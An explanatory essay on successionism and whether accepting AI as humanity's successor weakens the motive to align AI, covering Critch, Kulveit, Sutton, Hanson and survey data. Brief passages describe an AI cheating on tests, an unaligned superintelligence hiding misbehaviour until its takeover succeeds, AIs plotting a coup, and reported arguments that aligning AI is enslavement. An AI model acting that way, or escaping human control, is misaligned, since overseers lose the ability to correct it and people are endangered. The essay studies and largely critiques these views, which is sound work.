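# Does accepting AI as humanity's successor weaken the motivation to align AI?

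## What it means to accept AI as humanity's successor

Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue what its makers or humanity intend, and also the state of having succeeded. The work is hard because developers do not specify an advanced system's goals directly. They train it on examples and reward it for results, and it can end up with goals that only resemble the intended ones. A program rewarded for passing tests, for instance, may learn to cheat on them. An unaligned AI is an advanced AI whose goals are not the ones its makers or humanity would have chosen. If people lost control of such a system, meaning they could no longer correct or stop it, its goals would determine what happened next, whatever people wanted.

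Succession is the passing of control over the future, or of existence itself, from humans to AI. Most people who work on alignment regard that prospect as a catastrophe, but some AI researchers and writers think it would be acceptable or even good, a view called successionism. This view worries people who want AI to be safe for humans, because someone content to see machines inherit the world seems to have less to lose if the machines turn out wrong. Whether that follows depends on what exactly the person accepts, and people use "succession" to mean several different things.

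### Several views under one name

The narrowest definition comes from Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley. *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (Critch, 2024) defines successionists as people who foresee that AI will cause human extinction within our lifetimes and accept it. Believing that AIs will form one or more new species is not enough, and admiring AIs is not required. Critch's list of attitudes that can lead to successionism includes the belief that AIs are humanity's children, but also egoism and shortsightedness, so an executive who expects to die anyway and cares only about the next decade's profits could count. Critch also points out that an AI may be "aligned" in the sense of obeying a user who does not care whether humanity survives. Obedience to an AI's makers can conflict with loyalty to humanity, and the standard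 definition of alignment obscures this by referring to "makers or humanity".

Sigal Samuel's definition in Vox, which Émile Torres (2026) quotes in *“AI Successionism” Is Dangerously Misleading*, differs on both counts. Samuel's successionists see AI as "our rightful heir" and possibly our moral superior. They would hand over the world to it even if that meant human extinction, and they think it wrong to restrain AI or align it with human values. This definition includes opposition to alignment, so it settles in advance how successionism affects alignment. The broader definition, which counts anyone who finds succession acceptable or desirable as a successionist, does not settle that question.

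Even the broad sense combines two claims that a person can hold separately. Control successionism is the view that AI rather than human judgement should steer the future. In a mild version, AIs that can't be bribed take over some of the work of government. In a strong version, humans should not make the choices even in their own lives. Experiential successionism is the view that AI experience could give the world its value, so that a universe with AIs but no humans or other organic life could still be good, perhaps better than ours. Someone could accept the first claim and reject the second, picturing humans living contentedly for ages under the care of wise machines. Someone else could think that conscious machines might one day matter as much as people do, and still insist that people decide whether to build them. If an AI governed superbly but felt nothing, a control successionist might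 be satisfied, but an experiential successionist would get none of the AI experience they hoped for.

Torres, a philosopher and a fierce critic of Silicon Valley's futurism, objects to the word because it conceals a group that rejects replacement by AI but still wants our species to give way to something else. These people hope to become the "posthumans" who take over, by merging with machines or copying their minds into computers. Torres cites Sam Altman of OpenAI, who has argued that humans must merge with machines to survive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, who has written that digital human minds might someday help humanity transcend its physical limits. AI successionists, by contrast, would build separate beings that displace us "like an invasive species let loose on an island". Torres calls both camps pro-extinctionist.

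The first part of the objection holds, since this group exists and "AI successionism" does leave it out. The charge that the group is pro-extinctionist is weaker. Many in the group say they want posthumans and ordinary humans to live side by side, which Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres counts them as pro-extinctionist anyway, predicting that posthumans would find humans useless and in the way, and that our species would soon die out. But people who do not share that prediction have not accepted human extinction. Torres grants that Amodei would probably never say in public that biological humans should die out. By Torres's own description, the group firmly favours alignment, because its members are counting on an aligned superintelligence to transform them.

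### From Moravec to the "biological bootloader"

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea its classic modern form in *Mind Children* (1988), which treats succession as the next stage of evolution. Humans inherit both genes and a growing body of culture, which they store in brains, libraries and computers. So far culture has needed humans to carry it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, they can pass culture from one generation to the next without us, and "our DNA will find itself out of a job". He called the result a "postbiological" world and insisted that it was not oblivion.

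When Charles Platt interviewed him for Wired in 1995, Moravec rejected the word "demise". He said the robots would be "a continuation of us" and would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of its parents. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because children replace people who were going to die anyway, and they keep the species going.

Moravec expected robots to surpass humans, but he still thought they needed restraint. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), robot companies support humans in comfortable retirement, and only humans can vote. The law requires every robot company to carry an elaborate version of Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics in its software, and other companies suppress any that go rogue. Superintelligence may grow without limit only in space, because on Earth it would be too dangerous. This is in effect alignment work, though Moravec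 thought it would be fairly easy, a matter of some "tuning" until the machines respected the spirit of their laws.

The idea reached the people who run AI companies well before the public heard much about it. The best-known argument over it took place at Elon Musk's 44th birthday party in Napa Valley in July 2015, between Musk and Larry Page, then chief executive of Google. The physicist Max Tegmark was a guest. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark (2017) recalls Page arguing late into the night that digital life is the natural and desirable next step in cosmic evolution. Page said the outcome was almost certain to be good if people let digital minds be free and did not try to stop or enslave them. Musk kept asking why he was so confident that digital life would not destroy everything we care about. At times Page accused him of being "specieist". Speciesism ordinarily means giving a being's interests less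 weight only because of its species. Critics usually bring the charge over the treatment of animals, but Page extended it to digital minds.

Three sources support the story, though not all of its details. Tegmark was there, and he writes of Page with affection while disagreeing with him. For *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times report, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) spoke to two people who had attended the party. They also report the insult, and add that Page expected humans to merge with machines and many kinds of intelligence to compete for resources until the best won. The third source is Musk, who has told the story often, but not always with the same date. Fortune (2023) reports that Walter Isaacson's biography of him places a quarrel with Page over AI replacing humans at a birthday celebration in 2013.

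Musk has since repeated it under oath. On 28 April 2026, testifying in Oakland in his lawsuit against OpenAI, he told the jury that the company exists because Page called him a "specieist", as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. In the starkest version of the exchange, reported in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Musk testified that he had asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, and that Page replied this would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survived. Neither Tegmark's account nor the New York Times reporters' account includes that reply. Musk is the only source for it, and he was testifying in support of his own case. Page had not commented, according to *At his OpenAI trial, Musk relitigates an old friendship*, a news report from the trial.

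Five months later Musk himself seemed to change sides. In August 2014 he had written that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader" for digital superintelligence (Davis, 2026, *The Silicon Man*, Arena Magazine). A bootloader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. On 5 October 2026 he posted that spreading superintelligence to the stars is "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects the reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took Musk to be ready to replace humans with machines, and Dean Ball of OpenAI took him to be saying that we are building a successor species. The post does not go quite that far. Musk did not say what happens to humans once superintelligence is running, and IBTimes UK (2026), in its report on the post, notes that he continued to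 highlight the risks of AI. The post shows how little a person's vocabulary reveals about which kind of succession, if any, they accept.

### How acceptance could change the motive

A toy model makes the disagreement easier to see. It comes from none of these writers, and its numbers are invented. Suppose the future can go one of two ways: a good outcome worth *G*, or an unaligned AI in control, worth *U*. Without some piece of alignment work, the chance of the good outcome is *p*. With it, the chance is *p* + *d*. The expected value of the future is *pG* + (1 − *p*)*U* without the work and (*p* + *d*)*G* + (1 − *p* − *d*)*U* with it. Subtract the first from the second and *p* drops out:

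motive to do the work = *d* × (*G* − *U*)

The motivation to align AI is how much alignment work raises the chance of a good outcome, multiplied by how much better that outcome would be than the unaligned one.

| What the person thinks | Rise in chance (*d*) | Good outcome (*G*) | Unaligned outcome (*U*) | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An unaligned AI would make a worthless future | 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 1 |
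| An unaligned AI would be nearly as good | 0.01 | 100 | 90 | 0.1 |
| Even odds on which of those two is right | 0.01 | 100 | 45 | 0.55 |
| Things will almost certainly go well anyway | 0.001 | 100 | 0 | 0.1 |
| A free AI beats one that serves humans | 0.01 | 100 | 120 | −0.2 |
| A good AI successor would be welcome, an unaligned one worthless | 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 1 |

The second row shows the critics' worry: a person who thinks an unaligned AI would be nearly as good as an aligned one has a tenth of the ordinary motive. The last row shows the reply. A good successor is an AI to which it would be morally good to hand the future, whether or not it does what humans want. Someone who would welcome one sees a second way for things to go well, but doesn't see the bad outcome as any better. If an unaligned AI would produce nothing of value, that person keeps the full motive. They may direct it toward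 somewhat different work, though, because making an AI good is different from making it obedient.

The fourth row comes to 0.1, like the second, but for a different reason. If the chance of a good outcome is already 0.999, work can raise it by at most 0.001. In Musk's testimony, Page is content so long as some AI survives, which puts him in the second row. As Tegmark remembers him, Page expected free digital minds to turn out well, which puts him closer to the fourth. Evidence that they might turn out badly should change the view Tegmark remembers. It would not change the view Musk describes, because that would take an argument about what is worth valuing.

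Much therefore depends on the figure for *U*, and people who seem to have different values may only be imagining different AIs. Scott Alexander's blog post *Should The Future Be Human?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2024) describes two possible futures. In one, robots and cyborgs settle the galaxy, argue about politics, make art we could not understand and remember us fondly. In the other, an AI with no consciousness turns everything, including humans, into paperclips. Alexander first thought the difference in values between Page and Musk was unbridgeable, then found that he could take either side depending on which future he imagined. He expects the default outcome to fall somewhere between these two futures.

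The model leaves out the most common objection to succession, that killing people or pushing them aside is wrong whatever follows. Alexander imagines an alien fleet coming to kill all humans and take the Earth's resources. The aliens are more advanced than we are, and presumably conscious, with hopes of their own. He thinks we should stop them if we can, and bets that even Page would agree, because the rights to life, liberty and property outrank any comparison of civilisations. Lowering *U* does not capture this objection, because a good enough successor could always make up for the reduction, and a right is supposed to hold however good the successor is. A person who believes in such rights can put 90 or even 120 in the table and still have a strong reason to prevent an AI from taking over by force. That reason weakens if people give way freely, and Moravec told Platt that his robots would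 arrive through the market, as products people chose to buy. It is unclear, though, whether a whole species can consent through individual purchases.

The formula also leaves out self-interest. Someone may rate a machine future at 90 and still want to live, or want their children to. It leaves out the option of waiting, too. A person unsure whether *U* is 0 or 90 might do best to postpone any irreversible step until they know more. Finally, the formula gives the motive a person would have if they acted only on their beliefs about value. Few people do, especially in an industry that pays as well as AI.

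## The warning that acceptance weakens the will to align AI

Andrew Critch has made the most detailed case that successionists are dangerous, using the term only for people who accept human extinction within our lifetimes. The small model suggests that they should care less about alignment, whereas Critch thinks a few of them could cause extinction even if researchers completely solved the technical problem of making AI obedient.

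### An economy that no longer needs people

In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch distinguishes two dangers. The first is that people lose control of one of the earliest systems with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any mental work a person can. The second, which Critch calls industrial dehumanization, begins after humanity has survived that stage and has AI that obeys. In this second danger, the economy gradually comes to serve machines and stops sustaining people.

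Critch uses "machine economy" for industries such as mining, construction, manufacturing and freight, which produce and maintain machines. The human economy, which includes health care, farming, education and entertainment, serves only people. For now the machine economy needs people as workers and customers, but with obedient AGI, companies could automate the work and sell to other automated companies until they no longer needed people in either role. Critch expects only 1 to 10 per cent of humanity to tolerate this willingly, but he expects that group to gain power as the process goes on. In his scenario, the human economy declines and people die from pollution, exhausted resources or war, eventually including those who went along with it. Obedient AI does not prevent this, because the machines obey owners who do not mind the result.

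Critch lists six attitudes that could lead someone to go along. The first two, egoism or tribalism and fixation on a short-term goal, require no opinion about AI. Critch compares people with these attitudes to tobacco companies that get rich by making others sick, and to oil executives who ignore global warming. A third is misanthropy, the feeling that humanity deserves to be destroyed for what it has done to the environment or to other species. People with the other three attitudes would sacrifice humanity for something they love more: a future of technologically transformed beings, an AI romantic partner, or AIs seen as our children. People with different attitudes can work together without saying which they hold.

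In the model, an egoist gives the whole comparison very little weight, rather than placing a high value on the unaligned outcome. Arguments about whether machines can have moral worth would not move them. Including egoists makes Critch's figure of 1 to 10 per cent more plausible, but it also makes the figure weak evidence of how many people think succession would be good.

Critch puts the chance of extinction through loss of control at 35 per cent and through industrial dehumanization at a further 50 per cent, which leaves a 15 per cent chance of survival. He places most of the first risk before 2030 and most of the second between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade.

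These figures imply, though Critch does not say so, that removing the second danger would raise the chance of survival much more than removing the first. Humanity has a 65 per cent chance of getting past the first danger and, if it does, a 50/65 chance, or about 77 per cent, of succumbing to the second. If alignment researchers removed the first danger entirely, and the second remained just as likely for a humanity that reached it, the chance of survival would rise only from 15 to 23 per cent. Removing the second danger alone would raise it to 65 per cent.

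On this argument, successionism makes alignment work less useful but doesn't make anyone less willing to do it. It lowers *d*, the difference the work makes to the chance of a good outcome, even for researchers who find succession appalling. Critch does not claim that alignment has lost staff or money to successionists. He says loss of control was neglected when he began to focus on it in 2010, but he no longer thinks it is. He is also glad that other people are working hard on obedience.

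The forecast rests on Critch's personal judgement, and its weakest step is the claim that a small minority would gain control of the world economy. Nearly all money, votes and soldiers belong to people who would oppose human extinction, so the minority can win only if everyone else misses what is happening or fails to act together. Critch expects this because AGI would make competition much fiercer, and a company that insists on employing people would presumably lose to one that does not. But competition that strong would push even people who hate the outcome to behave the same way. Dehumanization could then happen without successionists, so the danger could be real even if they are not responsible for it.

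Critch's remedy is for humanity to act like a special interest group that permanently influences regulation in its own favour. Industries that serve people have a commercial reason to lobby for keeping people alive and well, so he wants them to take a large enough share of the gains from AI to keep pace with the machine economy. He also supports movements that celebrate humanity and laws that require human involvement in industry, but thinks his audience has neglected business. He favours health care, partly because it raises alignment problems in practice, since an AI has to look after patients while respecting their autonomy and informed consent. The plan is somewhat circular, because a health industry depends on patients or governments that can pay. If the economy no longer needs human labour, their ability to pay will depend on the political power that Critch hopes the industry will help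 to preserve.

### Ideas that make the work easier to live with

Critch says little about why successionism should spread among the people who build AI. Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, proposes a mechanism in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025), which examines what helps ideas spread whether or not they are true. He begins with what he calls the builder's dilemma. Most people who work on making AI more capable know the basic argument for risk, that minds far more powerful than ours would probably not stay under our control or share our values, but they speed up the work anyway. Almost nobody wants to see themselves as the villain, so this conflict is uncomfortable, and ideas that relieve the discomfort spread more easily.

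The most soothing story for people building AI would be one in which they are heroes on the right side of history and the future is good. Successionism can be that story. If machines are our rightful and inevitable heirs, the people who build them are serving a great cause, and human obsolescence is no longer sad. Kulveit expects the pressure to adopt such ideas to grow as AGI gets closer, and to be strongest among people with close social ties to those developing it.

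He does not think builders usually turn to successionism. They can also tell themselves that the risk is low, that it is better for the good guys to build AI first, or that they can do more for safety by staying close to AI development. This last belief may even lead people into alignment work. The theory therefore predicts that some people at AI companies will become successionists, but not that most will.

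Kulveit also accuses successionists of switching between two claims. When challenged, they say only that some form of succession may happen one day and may even be desirable. The rest of the time they rely on a much stronger claim, that the kinds of succession we are likely to get if we do nothing to prevent them are good. In the small model, only the stronger claim weakens the case for alignment, because a person who would merely welcome a good successor can keep the full motive to align AI. But a person could slide from the weaker claim to the stronger one without noticing. Kulveit gives no example of a particular writer switching claims in this way, so the charge needs checking case by case.

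The AI researcher Richard Ngo, commenting on the essay, agreed that such forces are powerful and underrated but thought Kulveit had used the idea unfairly. Ngo wrote that a very similar essay could explain the spread of concern about AI safety. Worrying about the end of the world can also make a person feel heroic. Ngo also thought it bad form to explain opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred three separate pieces: a neutral account of how ideologies spread, a rebuttal of successionism, and only then an explanation of its appeal.

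Kulveit replied that he has somewhat similar concerns about the spread of pessimism about AI and has notes for an essay on it, but thought other writers had already covered the subject well. He said that readers get confused when he explains the theory without a case study, and that any case would have been controversial because explaining an ideology this way tends to weaken it. He accepted that he should have used several examples.

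Ngo is right that the mechanism cannot show successionism to be false, since a comforting belief can also be true. Kulveit said at the outset that he was setting truth aside, though he also called successionist ideologies "both false and dangerous" and listed brief counterarguments in an appendix. But even if successionism is true, the mechanism is still relevant to whether accepting it changes what people do.

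If Kulveit is right, the warning gets cause and effect partly backwards, because people first take jobs speeding up AI and then find a philosophy that lets them feel good about it. Talking them out of the philosophy might not change their work, because they could switch to another excuse. The belief could still do harm by removing discomfort that might otherwise have led them to quit or move into safety research. Another commenter doubted that successionists feel any such discomfort, saying they trust technological progress so completely that they never seriously consider the downsides. Interviews asking builders when they came to accept succession, and how they felt about their work before that, could help decide between the two accounts.

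### How common the view is

Critch also gives the only numerical estimate for AI developers. He thinks that more than 1 per cent of them, and perhaps as many as 10 per cent, feel okay with causing human extinction for the sake of other goals. He bases this on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably does not deserve to survive and that AI should replace it.

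Critch's estimate is good evidence that some people hold this view, but it doesn't reliably show how many. He spoke to a lot of people, but he did not choose them at random or ask them all the same question. Among 300 colleagues, 1 per cent would be three people and 10 per cent would be thirty, and it is easy to remember a handful of startling conversations as more than there were. Some of the people may also have been showing off, or thinking aloud about a distant future. The estimate could also be too low, since not everyone who holds such a view will admit it to a colleague who works on preventing extinction.

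Journalists give a similar impression. In a Wall Street Journal essay, which Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'* excerpts at length, David A. Price called acceptance of replacement a niche position with influential believers. Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft, told Price that AI researchers often talked this way at dinners and parties, and that they complained that people who favour humans over AI have caught a "mind virus". He thought that few people really believe it, but that they matter because they hold very influential positions. The best-known believer in the essay is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and dismisses much of the worry about AI safety. Landymore notes in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind* that Sutton is revered in the field but does not run a big technology company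 or design its models, so his influence differs from that of the people who do.

The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella has held gatherings about building a "worthy successor" to humanity. A WIRED report, reproduced in part by the Center for Genetics and Society, describes one in a $30 million mansion overlooking the Golden Gate Bridge. About 100 people came, according to Today's General Counsel's *AI Experts Gather to Brainstorm Humanity’s Future* (2025). These events show that the subject interests people in the industry, but attendance is a bad measure of belief in succession. For example, Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes an invitation-only symposium on the same theme, where the former congressman Brad Carson told the audience that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing.

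In *Handing over humanity*, written three weeks after she moved to San Francisco, the writer Ruxandra Teslo (2026) reports that successionism does not seem popular there, although she has overheard people say that it would be acceptable for humans to disappear if something better took their place. She much more often heard that a benevolent AI would end up ruling over a surviving humanity. One man who builds AI at a large laboratory told her, "It's not my preferred outcome", but he saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived, and did not think anyone could now stop it from arriving. He was more afraid that everyone would die.

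Teslo calls the view that humanity should entrust its future to AI "handoverism" and distinguishes it from successionism, though it is a form of control successionism in the broad sense of succession. The man she quotes does not approve of a handover. He would like people to stay in charge, but he expects a kindly AI to rule and fears extinction. Having given up on human control, he has every reason to work for a kindly AI over extinction, and alignment makes the difference between them. His resignation does weaken his motive to slow AI down or keep people in control. Some who actively favour handover also make it depend on alignment. Teslo quotes Scott Alexander, who would let a godlike AI choose its own direction and humanity's, but only once people had satisfied themselves that it was fully aligned.

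Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports handover and that the view is even more common inside AI companies. This is one observer's estimate of a community she had only recently joined in person, and a survey could easily produce a different number. Public statements may not settle the matter either, since Amodei has denied that he or Anthropic supports handover, but Williams thinks his writing and other company leaders' statements suggest otherwise.

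Surveys of the public are much better, though they cover a different population. Blue Rose Research asked slightly more than 2,000 Americans, a representative sample of adults, about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026), in *Building an unpopular world*, reports the results:

| View | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Oppose legal rights for AI | 72% |
| Want humans to make all major decisions | 68% |
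| View an AI-run future negatively | 67% |
| Reject living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% |
| Would push a button to stop AI from advancing | 58% |
| Want no superintelligent AI agents to exist | 45% |

In a separate poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, eight in ten Americans wanted humans to keep control of AI, as Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reported. Most Americans therefore reject control successionism even when the AI works as its makers hope. These figures don't directly measure views on human extinction, and they don't refute Critch, whose argument needs only a small minority. But they suggest that the minority would face heavy opposition if the public understood what was happening and could still intervene.

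### Whether it changes what people do

Nobody appears to have published a study that links acceptance of succession to what AI researchers choose to work on, so that kind of evidence is missing on whether successionists avoid alignment research, leave it sooner or fund it less. The claim that acceptance weakens the will to align AI rests on reasoning about motives and on what a few prominent people say.

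The indirect evidence is mixed. Sutton's attitude to AI safety fits the warning, but a person can doubt the risks for technical reasons and accept succession for moral ones, so the two views may appear together without either causing the other. If Teslo's estimate of support for handover is even roughly right, many people whose job is to make AI safe accept that AI should eventually be in charge, so accepting handover is compatible with doing alignment work. But these people might work harder or on different problems if they rejected handover, and the estimate doesn't cover people who accept extinction.

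Motives are also hard to infer from behaviour. Zershaaneh Qureshi summarises a podcast interview with a writer who has held long, off-the-record conversations with researchers at the leading AI companies. These researchers acknowledge the risks and build anyway, which is the observation Kulveit's account starts from. Some are optimistic about what AI will do for humanity, some think its development is inevitable, some fear ending up in a "permanent underclass", and some believe they are building a worthy successor. A researcher who wants to escape the underclass may work just as fast as one who wants to replace humanity, so removing successionism from such a company might change little about what it builds.

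To show that the belief matters, a researcher would have to ask the same people at intervals which outcomes they would accept and what they were working on. If the warning is right, people who come to accept succession should then move away from alignment work more often than similar colleagues who do not. If Kulveit is right, many of them will have been working on capabilities before they came to accept it.

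Successionism has clearly changed Critch's own work. He began working on the control problem in 2012 and later did research at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an early AI safety organisation. By 2024 he was working on the problem for a day or a day and a half each week and putting most of his effort into a health-care company. He had moved away from the control problem partly because other people had taken it up, and partly because he feared what successionists would do with AI that obeyed them.

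## The view that there is little to fix

Someone might think alignment is hardly worth doing because it is unneeded, since AI will turn out well enough anyway, because it is impossible, or because it is wrong, since shaping a mind to serve us is a form of domination. Richard Sutton mainly argues that it is wrong. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for early work on neural networks, mainly thinks it is unneeded, as do many followers of effective accelerationism, a movement to develop AI as fast as possible. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has given all three reasons.

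Stopping AI from taking charge and giving it decent goals are separate tasks, so claims that either is impossible are easy to misread. Alignment work is pointless only if nobody can influence an AI's goals. Even then, anyone who expects those goals to be bad has a reason to delay AI or not build it.

### Sutton's four steps

Sutton argues that succession is inevitable. He says that no government or organisation runs humanity as a whole, and that people do not agree on how the world should be run. He also says that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works and will not stop at the human level, and that over time the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power. Sutton presented this argument in Shanghai in September 2025, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025), and again that month in Dwarkesh Patel's podcast interview *Richard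 Sutton*. He leaves open whether the successors will be AIs or people who have enhanced themselves with AI.

Without a world government, a country that holds back may fall behind one that does not. Cooperation is still possible, since countries with very different interests agreed to phase out the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The argument's last step is also less certain than it sounds, because the cleverest people do not run most countries. Sutton could reply that the gap between a superintelligence and a person would be more like the gap between a person and a chimpanzee, and chimpanzees now survive only where humans let them.

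Even if Sutton is right about all of it, his argument shows only that something more intelligent will inherit power. It does not show that every possible successor would be equally good, and Sutton does not claim that. He told Patel that the possibilities include both good and bad outcomes. If a handover is certain, the character of the successor may be the most important thing people can still influence, which would make alignment matter more.

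### Sutton's case against control

Sutton's objection to alignment comes from a separate argument. Rifat reports in *What is the future of AI alignment?* that, at a University of Toronto conference in 2023, Sutton called it arrogant to presume that human goals are best and asked who would have the authority to define them. He said that it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and that some might be more like citizens, living peacefully alongside people with different goals, as people already do. He did not want this freedom for some systems, such as self-driving vehicles.

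He has since made the argument more political. NUS's *Experience beats knowledge* (2025) quotes him as saying in a 2025 lecture in Singapore that many calls for safety "are really calls for centralised control". He thinks such control would stifle cooperation, which he regards as the source of everything good. His examples include calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power, according to The Logic's *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’*. BetaKit's *New Turing Award winner Richard Sutton calls doomers “out of line”* quotes him as saying, when he won the award, that "the doomers are out of line and the concerns are overblown". He was more afraid that AI would become a scapegoat for the world's problems, but he also said he would not work on military AI.

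The worry about central control is reasonable, because an authority that decided who may build AI and what the AI may value would have enormous power and could abuse it. But this is an argument about regulation. Developers could each try to make their AIs honest and unwilling to kill on their own, with no authority over them. Sutton's examples are all restrictions on what people may do, not attempts to give an AI good values.

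Sutton's field also makes it hard to avoid shaping an AI's goals. In reinforcement learning, which he helped found, a program tries different actions and learns to repeat the ones that earn a reward. He told Patel that a system without goals is not intelligent, and that the right thing to do is whatever gets the reward. Somebody has to decide what earns the reward, or design the process that decides. Builders who decline to align an AI still shape its goals, but with less thought about where those goals might lead.

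Sutton even foresees a version of the alignment problem among AIs. He imagines an AI that sends out copies of itself to learn and then absorbs what they have learned. He warned Patel that the incoming material could contain hidden goals that "can warp you and change you", and he expects this to become a big concern. If a superintelligence needs to worry about hidden goals in another AI, people presumably do too.

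Sutton would change the world the AI lives in, rather than the AI itself, so that cooperation is the natural thing for it to do. This is a serious alternative, since incentives keep many selfish people honest. But incentives work best when each side has something the other needs, and Sutton himself expects power to move to the most intelligent. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) make a point like Critch's, but extend it to states and cultures. They argue that these, like economies, have reliably served human interests only because they needed people to take part. They may overstate this, because rich countries also look after many people who will never work. But those people have relatives and fellow citizens with votes and money, and under succession people might have little of either.

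### What Sutton granted Patel

Patel accepted the four steps and asked which kinds of succession would be good. Sutton first encouraged him to think positively. He described the universe as passing from dust to stars, then to planets and life, and now to designed beings. He said living things copy themselves without understanding how they work, whereas designers can understand and deliberately change what they make. People could choose, he said, to be proud of AIs as their offspring or horrified by them as strangers.

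Patel replied that kinship was not enough to reassure him, because the Nazis were human and people would still worry about handing power to a generation of Nazis. Sutton answered that most people already have little influence over who controls states or atom bombs. He was open to change because he thought the present situation was "pretty bad". Patel said that a Russian fed up with the tsar should still have asked what kind of change the Bolsheviks were offering.

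Sutton then agreed that we should be concerned about the future and "try to make it good". But he wanted people to recognise their limits and not feel entitled to permanent control because they were here first. He thought it better to work on local goals, such as one's own life and family, because people who insist that the whole future go their way will end up in conflict.

Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, giving them sound values without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether any universal values exist. Patel did not think so, but said that parents still teach children to be honest and to refuse to do harm. Sutton did not reject this. He added that change should be voluntary "rather than imposed on people", which he called very important. He also said that children will still come up with values their parents find strange.

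By the end, the two men were closer than Sutton's remark about doomers suggests. Doubt about universal values is a good reason not to fix one complete moral code in every AI, but a much weaker reason not to teach honesty, which people with very different moral codes value. The demand that change be voluntary would require AIs to accept it when people say no, even if they were powerful enough to ignore them, and making a powerful AI accept a refusal is one of the central problems of alignment. The demand also fits badly with the claim that succession is inevitable, since most Americans in the Blue Rose Research survey viewed an AI-run future negatively, and a change that nobody can stop would happen whether or not they consented.

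Sutton has kept the same public message despite these concessions. In the abstract of a February 2026 talk, *The future of AI*, he wrote that if AI is the inevitable next big step in the development of the universe, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". In July he left the company Keen to start his own laboratory, where he wants to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts (Constantin, 2026, *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*). An AI that keeps learning after its release can also keep changing, so testing it beforehand would reveal less about the goals it ends up with.

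### Hanson on AIs as our descendants

In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson, an economist who worked as an AI researcher from 1984 to 1993, argues that AIs are our descendants, much as Moravec thought. He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us code for our behaviour and our descendants' behaviour, and says that most human genes in this sense are now in culture, not DNA. People are giving AIs cultural traits such as laughter, friendship, law and liberty, he argues, and AIs that build better AIs will tend to pass them on. He therefore considers fighting AIs because they are strange an evolutionary mistake, and compares it to forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day come to dominate.

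On this definition, whether AIs are our descendants depends on which traits they inherit. An AI that imitated friendship only while it was useful would not pass the trait on. A large part of alignment is finding out whether an AI really has such traits, and instilling them if it does not. Hanson describes alignment as making AIs "totally eternally enslaved or mind-controlled". That is a fair complaint about demanding permanent obedience, but not about instilling traits like kindness, which parents teach their children without enslaving them.

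He has also argued that there is no hurry. In 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said it was the wrong time to put a lot of effort into AI risk, because people would know more later and could use the resources for something else meanwhile. In the 2023 Quillette essay, he wrote that AIs were at least decades from being able to replace humans on most job tasks, and that developers test them often enough to notice bad behaviour. That forecast already looks much too slow, and the case for waiting gets weaker as AI gets stronger. *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disputes the claim about testing, arguing that companies fix the bugs whose effect on revenue they can measure, and that an unaligned superintelligence would have no reason to hurt revenue before its takeover succeeded.

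Hanson thinks recent progress has set off an instinctive fear of strange and powerful "others", and that people would have voted against most past changes if they had foreseen them clearly. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith takes this diagnosis seriously in his essay series "Otherness and control in the age of AGI". In one of the essays, *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, he reconstructs the argument as follows. People who worry about AI fear future AIs much more than future humans because they expect AIs to be more likely to murder people, overthrow governments and violate property rights, and more likely to have values that would leave the future almost worthless. Hanson thinks both expectations are false. If he is right, the extra fear is only partiality towards our own group.

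The argument therefore depends on AIs being no more dangerous than future humans. Hanson says that developers will design AIs to fill roles much like those of humans, so AIs will think and act roughly as humans do, and that law and social pressure will restrain them as they restrain us. Carlsmith thinks this is too hasty, because an AI can fit into the economy without sharing human values, and laws may not protect people once AIs have most of the hard power. He also points out that tolerance has never required giving power to murderers, and that many people who fear being killed by AIs already care about the welfare of digital minds.

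A reader of Carlsmith's essay defended Hanson by arguing that AIs would not act as one group. The reader compared them to clever people, who could perhaps defeat everyone else if they joined forces but have no common cause. An AI planning a takeover would have to tell other AIs, and any of them might report it. Another reader replied that this seems to assume there are many reliably aligned AIs. Without them, an AI that refuses to join the plot may care no more about humans than the plotters do. Competition between AIs could make a sudden coup harder, but alignment work would help produce AIs that would report one.

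### If human values would change anyway

Hanson's more original argument concerns value drift, in which a population's values change over generations until earlier generations would not endorse them. Human culture is very flexible, and he thinks it has changed at roughly the same rate as technology and the economy. He expects that rate to rise at least fiftyfold in the next century or so. Our human descendants would then soon have values very different from ours even without AI, yet nobody calls for halting human reproduction until we can guarantee our great-grandchildren's values.

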